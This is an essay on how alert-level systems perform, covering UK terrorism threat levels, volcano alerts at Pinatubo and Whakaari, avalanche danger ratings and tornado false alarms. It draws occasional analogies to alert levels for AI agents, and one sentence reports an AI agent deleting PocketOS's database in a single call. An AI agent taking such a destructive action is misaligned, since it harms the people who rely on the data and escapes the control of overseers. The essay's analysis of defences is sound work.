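Since August 2006, JTAC has raised the British threat level nine times and lowered it nine times, and five of those reductions were from Severe to Substantial. The two lowest levels have gone unused for twenty years, much as the American alert level never went below yellow, but the repeated reductions show that British officials were not simply afraid to lower the level.

They also had evidence for keeping the level out of the lower half of the scale. When JTAC reduced it to Substantial in November 2019, Neil Basu, the head of counter-terrorism policing, stressed that an attack was still likely. He cited around 800 live investigations and 24 attack plots, according to TWinFM, a news site for building managers. That caseload would have made it hard to call an attack "possible but not likely".

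The breadth of the question matters even more. The national level measures the chance of an attack anywhere in the country, and one person with a knife is enough. Suppose that each of the United Kingdom's twelve regions and nations had a 10% chance of an attack over some period, independently of the others. An attack would be unlikely in any one of them, but the chance of at least one somewhere would be:

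1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

Every region could then accurately be rated Moderate while the country as a whole was rated Substantial. Levels have differed in a similar way by type of threat. MI5 used to publish a separate level for Northern Ireland-related terrorism in Great Britain, and in March 2018 it lowered that level to Moderate while the level for international terrorism stayed at Severe. MI5 was evidently willing to use the lower half of the scale when the threat it was assessing was narrow enough.

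Northern Ireland's own level provides some evidence on the other side. It stayed at Severe from September 2010 until March 2022, then fell, rose again a year later, and fell again a year after that. The threat itself may have been constant for eleven and a half years and then changeable for two, or officials may have found it easier to change the level after lowering it once. The Committee's finding that analysts set the level higher in May 2005 than their definitions supported also suggests some reluctance to set a low level.

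On balance the national level looks accurate, but it covers such a broad risk that two of its five settings hardly ever apply. Similarly, if a company kept a single alert level for the chance that anyone, anywhere, would send one of its AI agents a hostile instruction, that level would always be high. Separate levels for the agent that reads outside mail and the agent that only queries an internal database could fall more easily.

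### Severe since April 2026

On 29 April 2026 an attacker stabbed people in Golders Green, an area of north London with a large Jewish community. JTAC raised the level from Substantial to Severe the next day. The government's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) gave the stabbing as one reason. It said the threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups in Britain had also been rising for some time. It also mentioned threats linked to foreign states, which it said were encouraging violence, including against Jews.

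The same notice defined Severe as meaning that an attack was highly likely "in the next six months". Without a stated period, "highly likely" could describe almost any persistent danger. If the chance of an attack were a constant 10% a month, the chance of at least one attack would be 47% within six months and 92% within two years.

The government has not used the time limit consistently. Its *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), published a day later, left it out. The list of definitions on the government web page *Terrorism and national emergencies* also lacked it in June. But the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025 (accessible)* (2026) used it again on 14 October, when the level was still Severe.

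By then the original six months had almost ended, and the new statement's forecast ran to April 2027. The six months is therefore a forecasting period that restarts each time officials repeat it, and the level does not lapse when it ends. ProtectUK states that threat levels have no set expiry date, although JTAC reviews them regularly. *U.S. Embassies Issue Europe-Wide Terror Alert Ahead of Christmas* (Uniyal, 2026) still gave the level as Severe on 18 November, more than six months after the rise.

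It had by then outlasted both short periods at Severe in 2020–2022. The stated reasons make a long stay more likely, because no single arrest could show that a general rise in extremism is over. In October the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, said that extreme right-wing terrorism accounted for a significant part of the increased threat. He described more cases where anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievances were turning into terrorist intent, according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*.

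A fixed period would let outsiders score the forecasts. Since 2006 the level has been at Severe for the equivalent of about 21 six-month periods. If "highly likely" meant an 80% chance, attacks should have occurred in about 17 of them. The past record is not a fair test, because the earlier notices gave no period and the level covered fewer kinds of terrorism before 2019. Future periods could provide one if someone also decided how to count the plots that police stop. Otherwise, a prevented attack would look like a false alarm, as with the American alerts.

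### What people do at each level

The government asks the public to do much the same thing whatever the level. In September 2017, when the level was Critical, the prime minister told people to go about their business normally and be vigilant. Two days later, when it was Severe, the home secretary, Amber Rudd, asked them to be "vigilant but not alarmed". When MI5 lowered one of its levels to Moderate in March 2018, Rudd asked people to report suspicious activity "regardless of the threat level". The notice of 1 May 2026 recommended "remaining alert but not alarmed". This advice is reasonable, but people can follow it without knowing the level.

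Businesses have little more to act on, because Substantial and Severe share the same response level, Heightened. After the rise in April, ProtectUK (2026) said any extra measures should be ones that sites could sustain. If its current pairing of threat and response levels had applied since 2006, a site that followed it exactly would have stayed at Heightened for all but 13 days of those twenty years, and used emergency measures only on those days.

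The critical level comes closer to passing the test of a working alert. The two alerts in 2017 ended within days and brought visible measures, including soldiers at guarded sites and more armed police in public. It is unclear whether those measures prevented another attack, because the police were also arresting suspects.

There is little evidence on whether ordinary people know the threat level or change their behaviour because of it. When the Intelligence and Security Committee called the system confusing to the public, it relied on ministers and officials and cited no survey. The government's 2026 notices give no figures either. American pollsters, by contrast, had found by 2003 that most people could name the current alert colour and that few had changed their routines.

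## Volcano alert levels

Mount Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions broke out on its slopes on 2 April 1991. Many people living nearby did not know it was a volcano. About ten weeks later, it produced one of the largest eruptions of the twentieth century, but most of the people in the greatest danger had already left.

The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) had no instruments on Pinatubo. It installed some within days, advised everyone within 10 km of the summit to leave, and asked the US Geological Survey (USGS) for help. *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, a chapter by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues in the scientific volume *Fire and Mud*, describes how the joint team worked. The scientists could not promise a prediction because nobody had recorded what Pinatubo did before its earlier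 eruptions, so on 13 May they introduced a scale of unrest.

| Level | Signs at the volcano | Stated meaning | Raised in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | Quiet | No eruption in the foreseeable future | |
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | No eruption imminent | Not used |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence of magma | Magma probably rising; could eventually lead to an eruption | 13 May |
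| 3 | High and increasing unrest, including faster ground movement and more gas | Eruption possible within two weeks if the trend continues | 5 June |
| 4 | Intense unrest, including continuous tremor or many low-frequency earthquakes | Eruption possible within 24 hours | 7 June |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress | 9 June |

The scientists deliberately used "possible" to mean that they could no longer rule out an eruption, within two weeks at level 3 and within 24 hours at level 4. Reporters and residents took both statements as predictions. One military commander thought level 4 meant he had 24 hours to empty his base. When level 4 had lasted a day without an explosion, the press complained that the forecast was wrong. The team later decided that a Filipino phrase meaning "might occur" would have been clearer than the English.

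### The evacuation of June 1991

On 3 June the scientists discussed moving to level 3 but held off, because the volcano had been "teasing" them for weeks. They raised the level two days later, after earthquakes had increased, gas emissions had suddenly dropped, and someone had reported a spine of new lava that turned out not to exist. The morning after they declared level 4, they confirmed that a dome of lava was growing at the surface. On 9 June observers reported a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and ash that few people survive, and PHIVOLCS raised the alert to level 5. That report was wrong too, but Punongbayan and colleagues believe the higher level persuaded more people to flee. The first large explosions came on 12 June and the climax on 15 June.

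About 10,000 Aetas, the indigenous people of the mountain, moved into evacuation camps at level 3. By level 5, about 25,000 people had left. On 10 June the US Air Force moved 14,500 people out of Clark Air Base, at the foot of the volcano, while the mayor of the neighbouring city accused the Americans of overreacting. By the end of 14 June the camps held 45,000 to 50,000 people. The alert level was only one cause of these evacuations. PHIVOLCS also recommended an evacuation radius, which grew from 10 km to 20, 30 and finally 40 km, and civil defence officials and military commanders had loosely tied their plans to the levels.

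USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* estimates that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives and possibly as many as 20,000. The agencies were judging their own work, and nobody can know how many people would have fled without a warning. But the lower figure is easy to believe, because about 20,000 Aetas lived on the slopes, the eruption destroyed their villages, and all but about 20 of them had been taken to safety. Forecasting and evacuation cost about $56 million, including earlier research, and prevented at least $250 million in property losses.

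Between 200 and 300 people died in the eruption, about 180 of them under collapsing roofs. A typhoon arrived on the same day and soaked the falling ash, making it much heavier. The alert level was at its highest, but the scientists had treated ash more as a nuisance than as a deadly hazard, so they underplayed the danger that killed most of the victims in their warning.

*People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports a PHIVOLCS survey of 234 households from the danger zones, carried out within a month of the eruption. Of these households, 58% had evacuated when and as advised, 11% had left without an order or before one came, 23% had delayed, 6% had sent away only some of the family or let members return, and 2% had never left. People who stayed behind mentioned crops ready for harvest, livestock, lack of transport and trust that their god, Apo Namalyari,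 would protect them. The survey covered only survivors, but too few people died to change the percentages much.

Communities that belonged to LAKAS, an Aeta organisation, responded better than the rest. Everyone in them received the warning, and all but one old man left promptly. Officials had explained the danger to them in person and shown them a video of what eruptions do to people and houses. This suggests that the explanation behind the alert levels was much of the reason they left. The pace of the volcano's activity also helped. Richard Hoblitt, one of the USGS scientists, told Live Science's *Pinatubo* that it had escalated steadily and at about the right speed for people to react.

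### The stand-down rule

A volcano's earthquakes can die down just before it erupts, even though the danger has not fallen. Rising magma causes earthquakes by breaking rock, but near the surface there is little rock left to break. The magma may also lose gas, thicken and stall.

The Pinatubo scheme therefore had written waiting periods. Once activity had dropped, the scientists would hold level 4 for one week before going to level 3, and level 3 for 72 hours before going to level 2. They also wanted the rule to ensure that the alert came down when the unrest eased. The same logic applies to attacks on AI agents, because if hostile messages stop, the attacker may have given up, or may have got in and no longer need to send them.

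The rule had few chances to apply. Before the eruption the level only rose. It then stayed at 5 until 4 September, when PHIVOLCS lowered it straight to 3, and the rule set no waiting period for leaving level 5. The next reduction, to level 2, came on 4 December. The 72-hour wait starts only once activity has fallen, so the three months at level 3 don't show whether the rule affected the timing of that reduction. Pinatubo provides a good reason to have a waiting period, but no evidence that this one prevented a premature all-clear.

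The scheme ran into serious trouble on 14 July 1992, when a new lava dome broke the surface. The dome was not hazardous in itself, but a growing dome is technically an eruption, and level 5 meant "eruption in progress". The designers had intended level 5 for large explosive eruptions but had left those words out to keep the scale simple. PHIVOLCS went from level 3 to level 5 and stayed there for 148 days. The wording required level 5 while the dome was growing, but the last 40 days came after growth had stopped. Residents could see no eruption, and Punongbayan and colleagues think the long alert probably reduced the credibility the scientists had earned the year before.

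Other people took level 5 too seriously. In 1991, level 5 had come with an evacuation radius of at least 20 km, and one town council assumed it still did, although the official danger zone now ended at 10 km. In a second survey, of 130 households between 10 and 20 km from the volcano, Tayag and colleagues found that 8% had received an evacuation order that PHIVOLCS never recommended. One community sent its women, children, elderly and sick to evacuation centres for about three months.

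PHIVOLCS revised the scale on 9 December 1992 and lowered the level to 2 the same day. The revised scale put growing domes at level 4. It replaced the two-week window with "days to weeks" and the 24-hour window with "hours to days". It set the waiting periods at 12 hours for leaving level 5 and two weeks for leaving level 4 or level 3. From then until the end of July 1994, PHIVOLCS raised the level three times and lowered it four times, so the longer waits did not stop the level from changing.

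PHIVOLCS's current scale for Pinatubo requires a wait before each step down: 24 hours at the top, two weeks in the middle and a month for each of the two lowest steps. It also gives a level a different name on the way down. Level 2 is "increasing unrest" when activity is rising and "decreased unrest" when it is falling, so residents can tell the direction of change as well as the level.

### Whakaari at level 2

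On 2 June 1991 Hoblitt objected that the Pinatubo scale made no allowance for an eruption with little or no further warning. Whakaari (White Island), a volcano about 50 km off the New Zealand coast, erupted that way in December 2019. Tour companies had been taking visitors into its crater.

RNZ's *White Island sulphur level 2nd highest since measurements began* (2019) reports that GNS Science, which monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, raised White Island's alert to level 2 in June 2019 after some of the highest gas readings since 2003. No eruption followed, and the level was back at 1 by late September. GNS Science raised it to 2 again on 18 November. Tours continued, and 22 people died when the volcano erupted on 9 December.

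Level 2 stood for "moderate to heightened" unrest. In *Whakaari/White Island*, the bulletin that announced the November rise, Rosenberg (2019) told operators that the hazards were greater than in previous weeks and that level 2 could include eruptions of steam, gas, mud and rocks, with little or no warning. Rosenberg also wrote that most measurements had not changed significantly and that the signals had several possible explanations.

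GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island* (2019), a bulletin issued on 3 December, six days before the eruption, described mud and debris shooting 20 to 30 metres into the air and said that the volcano might be entering a period when eruptions were "more likely than normal". It added that the current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors while it stayed on the far side of the crater lake. A tour operator could easily have read that sentence, which was about the mud, as reassurance about the whole visit.

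Neither bulletin included advice on whether to land, or a probability that would have helped operators decide. "More likely than normal" would have been true whether an eruption had become twice or fifty times as likely. GNS Science also could not raise the level above 2 to show growing concern, because levels 3 and above describe eruptions that have begun. It moved to level 3 in April 2025, for example, when ash appeared more often in the plume (1News, *Whakaari/White Island's volcanic alert level raised*, 2025). In 2019 the next change after level 2 was to level 4, which *Eruption occurred at White Island* (Kilgour, 2019) announced after the explosion.

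The scientists were right that an eruption had become more likely, and they said it might come without warning. But the scheme failed to get people to take the intended action, partly because it had not specified one. New Zealand let companies decide whether to sail, and those companies earned money only if they did.

PHIVOLCS, the Philippine volcano agency, takes a different approach to sudden steam explosions. At Kanlaon and Bulusan, it calls for a ban on entry within 4 km of the summit from level 1 upwards, and warns that explosions can happen even at level 0. The ban doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing an eruption, but it closes the crater to visitors for long periods in which nothing happens. The deletion of PocketOS's database was similarly sudden. The agent needed only one call, so no alert level could have risen in time. Companies have to guard against such accidents with restrictions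 that apply even when there are no warning signs.

### How often the alert comes first

Famous cases such as Pinatubo and Whakaari are a poor guide to how alert levels usually perform. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared alert levels with eruption dates for 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They looked at the 30 days before each eruption and sorted the alerts into five groups.

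| Group | What happened to the level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not rise | 75 | 39% |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | It rose but fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Almost | It rose beforehand, but not to a high alert | 28 | 14% |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high at the eruption | 10 | 5% |

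Winson and colleagues count "almost" and "timely" as appropriate, for a success rate of 19%. Many of the failures involved small eruptions, such as puffs of ash, that give little or no warning. For larger eruptions the rate rose to about 30%. Better instruments also helped. Alerts were appropriate for 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and for 43% at volcanoes with three or four plus other equipment.

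A sixth group of alerts, 33% of the total, went up and came down without an eruption. Winson and colleagues do not call these false alarms, because they checked the reports and found that the volcanoes had been restless, as the alert level indicated. If these alerts count as successes, 55% of all alerts were appropriate.

That is fair to the scientists, but a family that has spent a month in a camp will probably see it differently. The 33% also understates how often no eruption followed a warning, because the total includes 76 alerts raised only after the eruption had started. The published percentages imply that no eruption followed about 59 of the roughly 102 alerts raised in advance, which is a false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no event follows) of about 58%.

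The study measures whether the alert level matched what the volcano did, not how people responded. Three weeks before the 2019 eruption, Whakaari's alert level rose from 1 to 2, so that alert would count as appropriate under the study's criteria.

Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise levels more freely, since missed and late alerts far outnumber premature ones. That comparison leaves out most false alarms. Only five alerts were premature by their definition, but about 59 were not followed by an eruption, and alerts of that kind would become more common if observatories followed the advice. The advice may still be right where an eruption could kill thousands and precautions impose little burden. The Pinatubo team wished they had worried less about overstating the danger. Researchers have used tornado warnings to study more directly how much a false alarm reduces people's belief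 in later warnings.

In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, Papale makes the more basic objection that alert levels imply an ability to predict that knowledge of the volcano does not support. The figures for missed and late alerts support this objection for small eruptions. At Pinatubo, the scientists admitted they could not predict the eruption, but the scale was still useful because officials could tell from it when to prepare and when to move people.

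### What scientists weigh besides the volcano

A volcano's alert level is formally based on earthquakes, gas and ground movement. *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (Fearnley, 2013) examined how scientists set the level in practice, using interviews from 2007 to 2009 at the five volcano observatories that USGS ran, in Alaska, the Cascades, Hawaii, Long Valley and Yellowstone. Scientists struggled to interpret complex volcanic behaviour, and they also weighed social and environmental consequences when deciding whether to change the level. As a result, observatories in different places applied the same standard scale differently.

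Data from Winson and colleagues also support this. In one country, which they do not name, alerts were appropriate for 21% of eruptions at volcanoes with fewer than a million people living within 30 km, and for 45% at volcanoes with more. Better instruments at the volcanoes with more people nearby might explain part of the gap. Sinabung in Indonesia is a clearer example. In 2013 the authorities kept the alert below the highest level while ash columns rose 7 to 10 km, because the ash posed little risk to people on the ground. They waited to raise it until a collapse of the lava dome became likely, so that evacuations would match the danger to residents.

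That was a sensible way to decide on an evacuation, but it made the level harder to interpret. A pilot who saw a level below the maximum could not have told whether the eruption was weak or just far from any village. Britain avoids some of this confusion by having JTAC assess the terrorist threat and leaving the response to others. A security team that sets the alert level for a company's AI agents would face the same temptation as the volcanologists if it knew that a higher level would halt all the company's work. The team could record its estimate of the danger separately from its decision about permissions, so that a colleague could see when the two didn't match and ask why.

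## Avalanche ratings and tornado warnings

A volcano's alert level may not change for years, so people nearby get little practice using it. But avalanche forecasters publish ratings daily in winter, and American forecasters issue enough tornado warnings for researchers to compare places with many false alarms to places with fewer. Studies of these two hazards have measured how people interpret an alert level and whether false alarms stop them from acting on the next warning.

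### Five levels of avalanche danger

The North American avalanche scale runs from Low through Moderate, Considerable and High to Extreme. Each level has a number, a colour and a line of travel advice. In February 2026, four feet of snow fell on a weak snowpack in Colorado shortly before a holiday weekend. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that forecasters raised their ratings from Low and Moderate to Considerable and even High, a rating they rarely use.

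Avalanche danger rises much faster than the rating numbers. With each step up, avalanches become larger and easier to set off, and skiers can set them off in more places. *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) reports that attempts to measure the combined effect have found each level to be two to four times as severe as the one below. Extreme is four steps above Low, so it is between 2⁴ = 16 and 4⁴ = 256 times as severe.

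To find out whether users know this, Morgan and colleagues analysed a spring 2019 online survey of 3,195 people in Canada and the United States. Participants first typed the names of the levels from memory. They then used sliders to rate each level's severity from 0 (no avalanche hazard) to 100 (widespread large avalanches reaching the valley floor). Finally, they said how each level affected their decision to go out.

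About 69% recalled all five names in the right order. The figure was 32% among people with no avalanche training who went out ten or fewer days a winter, and 93% among the most experienced group.

On the sliders, about 65% of participants spaced the levels roughly evenly. Another 28% made the gaps smaller towards the top, and only 7% made them larger, which is the pattern in the scientific estimates. The table shows the midpoints implied by the model for the largest group, 46% of the sample. The last column starts from the same figure for Extreme and assumes that danger doubles from each level to the next, the lowest of the scientific estimates.

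| Level | Where the largest group put it | If danger doubles at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 6 |
| Moderate | 29 | 11 |
| Considerable | 49 | 23 |
| High | 70 | 45 |
| Extreme | 91 | 91 |

These people thought a High day was about 1.4 times as bad as a Considerable one, when it is at least twice as bad. Some of them may have used the slider as a simple ranking rather than a measure of severity, and Morgan and colleagues accept that the question was difficult. But people with professional training were no more likely to draw the correct curve, so avalanche instructors may be passing the mistake on to their students.

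### What skiers do with the rating

The mistake seems to have had little effect on whether people went out. About 91% said that an Extreme rating alone would keep them at home, and 62% said the same of both High and Extreme. How people spaced the levels did not predict their answers. Morgan and colleagues think the travel advice printed beside each level may guide people more than their sense of its severity does, but the survey did not test that explanation. Another possibility is that the comparison group was too small to show an effect, since almost everyone misread the scale and fewer than 200 people had roughly the right idea.

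People who went out less often and had less training relied more on the rating. Experienced users were more likely to read the detailed forecast and base their decision on it, even when the rating was High. This makes sense, because a beginner can follow a one-word rating but might not know what to do with a description of weak layers in the snow.

The survey probably makes users look better informed than they are, because avalanche centres advertised it on their own websites and three-quarters of the sample were backcountry skiers or snowboarders. It also relied on people's own accounts of what they did. Parking and permit records from Glacier National Park in British Columbia, which Morgan and colleagues cite, are better evidence of behaviour. Between 70 and 90% of local recreation took place when the danger was rated Moderate or Considerable. Visitors treated those two levels much alike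 when deciding whether to enter, but saw High as far more dangerous.

That is a problem because fatal accidents are most common at Considerable. One reason is that forecasters use the level so often. Between 2010 and 2019, Avalanche Canada rated the danger Low 24% of the time, Moderate 38%, Considerable 29%, High 6% and Extreme 0.1%. Some studies that adjust for how often each level is used find similar accident rates at Considerable and High. If the daily rates were equal, there would still be almost five times as many accidents at Considerable, because there are almost five times as many days at that level. The risk to each skier is probably greater at High, since fewer people go out on those days.

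Several researchers have proposed dropping Extreme, which would move Considerable from the middle of the scale into its upper half. Beginners would lose little, since most already stay home when the danger is rated High. But European services also use the scale to protect roads and villages, and need a level for rare disasters.

The Canadian figures also show that a public alert can come down routinely. Forecasters chose one of the two lowest levels 62% of the time, whereas Britain has never used the two lowest levels of its published terrorism scale. Avalanche forecasters have an easier job because they rate one region for a short period and can go and look at the snow. They also have to publish ratings so often that keeping the old rating is as much a decision as changing it.

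### Finer steps in Switzerland

In the winter of 2022–23, the Swiss avalanche service added sub-levels to its published ratings, increasing the number of steps from five to 13. Finer steps are useful if forecasters can choose between them accurately and if skiers plan differently as a result. Morgan and colleagues mention the change but give no results on either point.

There is some reason to doubt the forecasts' accuracy. In three regions of the Canadian Rockies, researchers compared each forecast with the forecasters' own assessment on the day. The two agreed for 84% of Low forecasts, 71% of Moderate, 69% of Considerable and 55% of High. They agreed for only 11% of Extreme forecasts, but there were very few of those. A Swiss study found a similar pattern. If forecasters choose the wrong level for 31% of Considerable forecasts, they will often choose the wrong third of that level too.

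On the other hand, finer steps make some mistakes less serious. Suppose the true danger is just below the line between Moderate and Considerable, and the forecaster puts it just above. The public forecast is then wrong by a whole level on a five-level scale, but by only one small step on the Swiss scale.

Most skiers may have little use for 13 steps. Most of the people in the North American survey responded to High and Extreme in the same way, so they were already using fewer than five levels. Sub-levels may be more useful to experts, or to officials deciding whether to close a road. In April 2025 the American Avalanche Association and the US Forest Service's avalanche centre were still asking people how they understood and used the original scale, according to Unofficial Networks' *Avalanche Danger Scale survey* (2025).

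### How to count false alarms

An avalanche rating is hard to prove wrong, because a High day can pass without an accident if everyone stays at home. A tornado warning is easier to score, because it covers a stated area for a stated time. The US National Weather Service issues one when a tornado seems imminent or has already formed, usually with advice to take shelter at once. If no tornado touches down within the stated area and time, the warning counts as a false alarm, even if one touches down just outside the area.

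Forecasters call a warning that a tornado does follow a hit, so the false alarm ratio is:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + hits)

Suppose a county receives 20 warnings in ten years and a tornado follows five of them. The false alarm ratio is 15/20, or 75%, which is close to the national figure. If two more tornadoes occur without a warning, the ratio does not change, although forecasters have now warned of only five tornadoes out of seven. They could reduce the ratio by warning only when almost certain, but they would miss more tornadoes.

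Alarms can be rare even when the ratio is high. The county in the example had no warning on more than 99% of days. For a coding agent, the equivalent ratio is the share of approval requests that concern harmless actions, and developers may see dozens of such requests in an afternoon.

Forecasters worry about the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have experienced many false alarms ignore a real warning. For a long time, most research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found little evidence of it.

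### More deaths where false alarms are common

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower false alarm ratios, adjusting for other differences such as tornado strength. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

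They also found that false alarms and lead time, the notice people get before a tornado arrives, affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Deaths matter more than survey answers, but they are indirect evidence of what people did. Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning. An area with many false alarms might also have flimsier houses or storms that are harder to see coming, and statistical adjustment can remove only measured differences.

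### Two surveys that disagree

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned residents of 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in each county. 804 people described what they had done. The researchers then looked up each county's actual false alarm ratio over three years.

People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to act. The published model implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. So if sheltering and doing nothing were equally likely in one county, about 38% of the people who did one or the other would shelter in a county whose ratio was ten points higher.

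These people did not seem to know how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated the frequency in their area at 1 or 2, although most of the areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. People's own estimates also did not predict whether they acted. Perhaps people learn from experience without keeping count, as someone may stop running for a bus that is usually late without knowing how often it is late.

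A few unusual counties could also have produced the result. The study covered 17 counties, so it had at most 17 different values of the actual ratio, regardless of how many people it surveyed. One county was the Bronx, in New York City, where the tornado came without a warning, and others were in rural Oklahoma and Mississippi. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

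Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern. In 2016 they surveyed about 4,000 people online in 12 southeastern states and matched the responses with five years of county records. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted after a tornado alert. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 8% higher for an estimate ten points higher.

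A possible explanation for this surprising result is that acting on warnings makes people more aware of false alarms, rather than the other way round. Someone who took their family into the bathroom to shelter will remember that the tornado never came, while a neighbour who slept through the warning has nothing to remember. The survey can't show which came first because it asked about both at the same time.

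Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree.

Trainor and colleagues asked about one event within weeks of it. Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado without limiting how long ago it happened, so their respondents had more time to forget or embellish what they did.

The southeastern records were also a poor measure of what residents had experienced. The average county had received only about 13 warnings in five years, so a single confirmed tornado would change its false-alarm ratio from 100% to 92%. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where the ratio was exactly 100%. This much chance variation makes a real link with behaviour harder to find.

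The telephone interviews also took place before most Americans received emergency alerts on their mobile phones, and an alert that buzzes in a pocket may be harder to ignore than a distant siren.

Deaths could also rise because of a change in behaviour too small to show up in a survey. Suppose 10% of people fail to shelter in one area and 12% in another, and only people who fail to shelter die. The same tornado would then cause 20% more deaths in the second area, an increase in the middle of Simmons and Sutter's range. A survey of 800 people would probably miss a difference of two percentage points.

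Other studies don't resolve the conflict. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to future warnings, but they asked about hypothetical warnings. Lim and colleagues cite a survey of Nebraska students in which those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter, the opposite of the southeastern result.

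The studies suggest that the cry wolf effect is real but modest. Many Americans still take shelter even though about three in four warnings are false. Lim and colleagues' respondents mostly expected to feel relief and gratitude after a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to follow the next warning, although 44% said they would be more critical of it.

Lim and colleagues conclude that a forecaster who is unsure should issue the warning. This advice suits tornadoes, because sheltering at home takes little time and failing to shelter can be fatal. It suits systems less well when each alarm is expensive, as it was for the American police forces that paid overtime at every orange alert. Tornado warnings also end at a stated time, so none of these studies measured what happens when people live under a raised alert level for months.

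People also care about why an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that didn't happen. Another 35%, a few of whom mentioned lies, described a warning that nobody had good reason to give. The Weather Service does not distinguish between the two and has no routine way of telling residents that a warning was false, or why. Respondents' definitions did not predict whether they took shelter, so explaining false alarms might do more for forecasters' reputation than for safety.

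People whose families had an emergency plan had more than twice the odds of taking any protective action as those whose families had none, although cautious families may be more likely both to make plans and to act.

### A probability with the advice

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students each played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell below freezing, in which case the penalty was $5,000. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the set-up in detail.

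The best policy is to salt whenever the expected penalty exceeds the cost:

probability of freezing × $5,000 > $1,000

That is true whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. A computer program advised most of the students on whether to salt, and the researchers set a different threshold for each group. Higher thresholds produced fewer false alarms. The table shows each version's record and the total cost to a student who always followed its advice. The last two columns follow from LeClerc's figures.

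| Program advises salting at | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Cost of always obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance or more | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% chance or more | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% chance or more | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% chance or more | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% cut the false alarm ratio by only 11 points and increased the number of missed freezes from two to 11 out of 18. Anyone who tries to win back trust by giving fewer warnings must accept more missed events in exchange for fewer false alarms.

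The students made worse decisions when the false alarm ratio was very high or very low, and lowering the ratio slightly made no significant difference. The worse decisions at the low end must be partly due to bad advice. The researchers did find a cry wolf effect, which InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes as moderate.

Showing the probability of freezing beside the advice, for example "30%", was simpler and worked better. Groups that saw the probability followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

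An earlier experiment in LeClerc's dissertation suggests why advice alone did so badly. Students who were told only whether to salt followed the advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. The advice was good, but about 60% of the nights on which it was to salt did not freeze. To a student who had just spent $1,000 on salt, a mild night made the advice look like a mistake. With a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing, the student would have known beforehand that a mild night was more likely.

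The probability alone did not work well either. Students who saw only the probability tended to take too many risks when the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting. Without the advice, most people would not guess that a 21% chance is worth acting on.

The experiment used students, small prizes and a task in which nobody could get hurt. The students also knew the exact consequences of a mistake, which people facing a tornado or a volcano rarely do. Even so, the bulletins that tour operators received before the Whakaari eruption lacked both things that helped the students, a probability and clear advice.

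### Words in the wrong order

A one-word label can work only if people know how the words rank in severity. The Storm Prediction Center, the part of the National Weather Service that forecasts severe thunderstorms, publishes a daily outlook with five risk levels. Grams and Bunting list them in *SPC Convective Outlooks* as Marginal, Slight, Enhanced, Moderate and High. The table lists them beside two other five-level scales.

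| Step | Avalanche danger | British terrorism threat | US storm outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Marginal |
| 2 | Moderate | Moderate | Slight |
| 3 | Considerable | Substantial | Enhanced |
| 4 | High | Severe | Moderate |
| 5 | Extreme | Critical | High |

"Moderate" is the second-lowest level for avalanches and terrorism but the second-highest for storms. A skier from Colorado who sees a Moderate storm risk on television could easily think the danger is fairly low.

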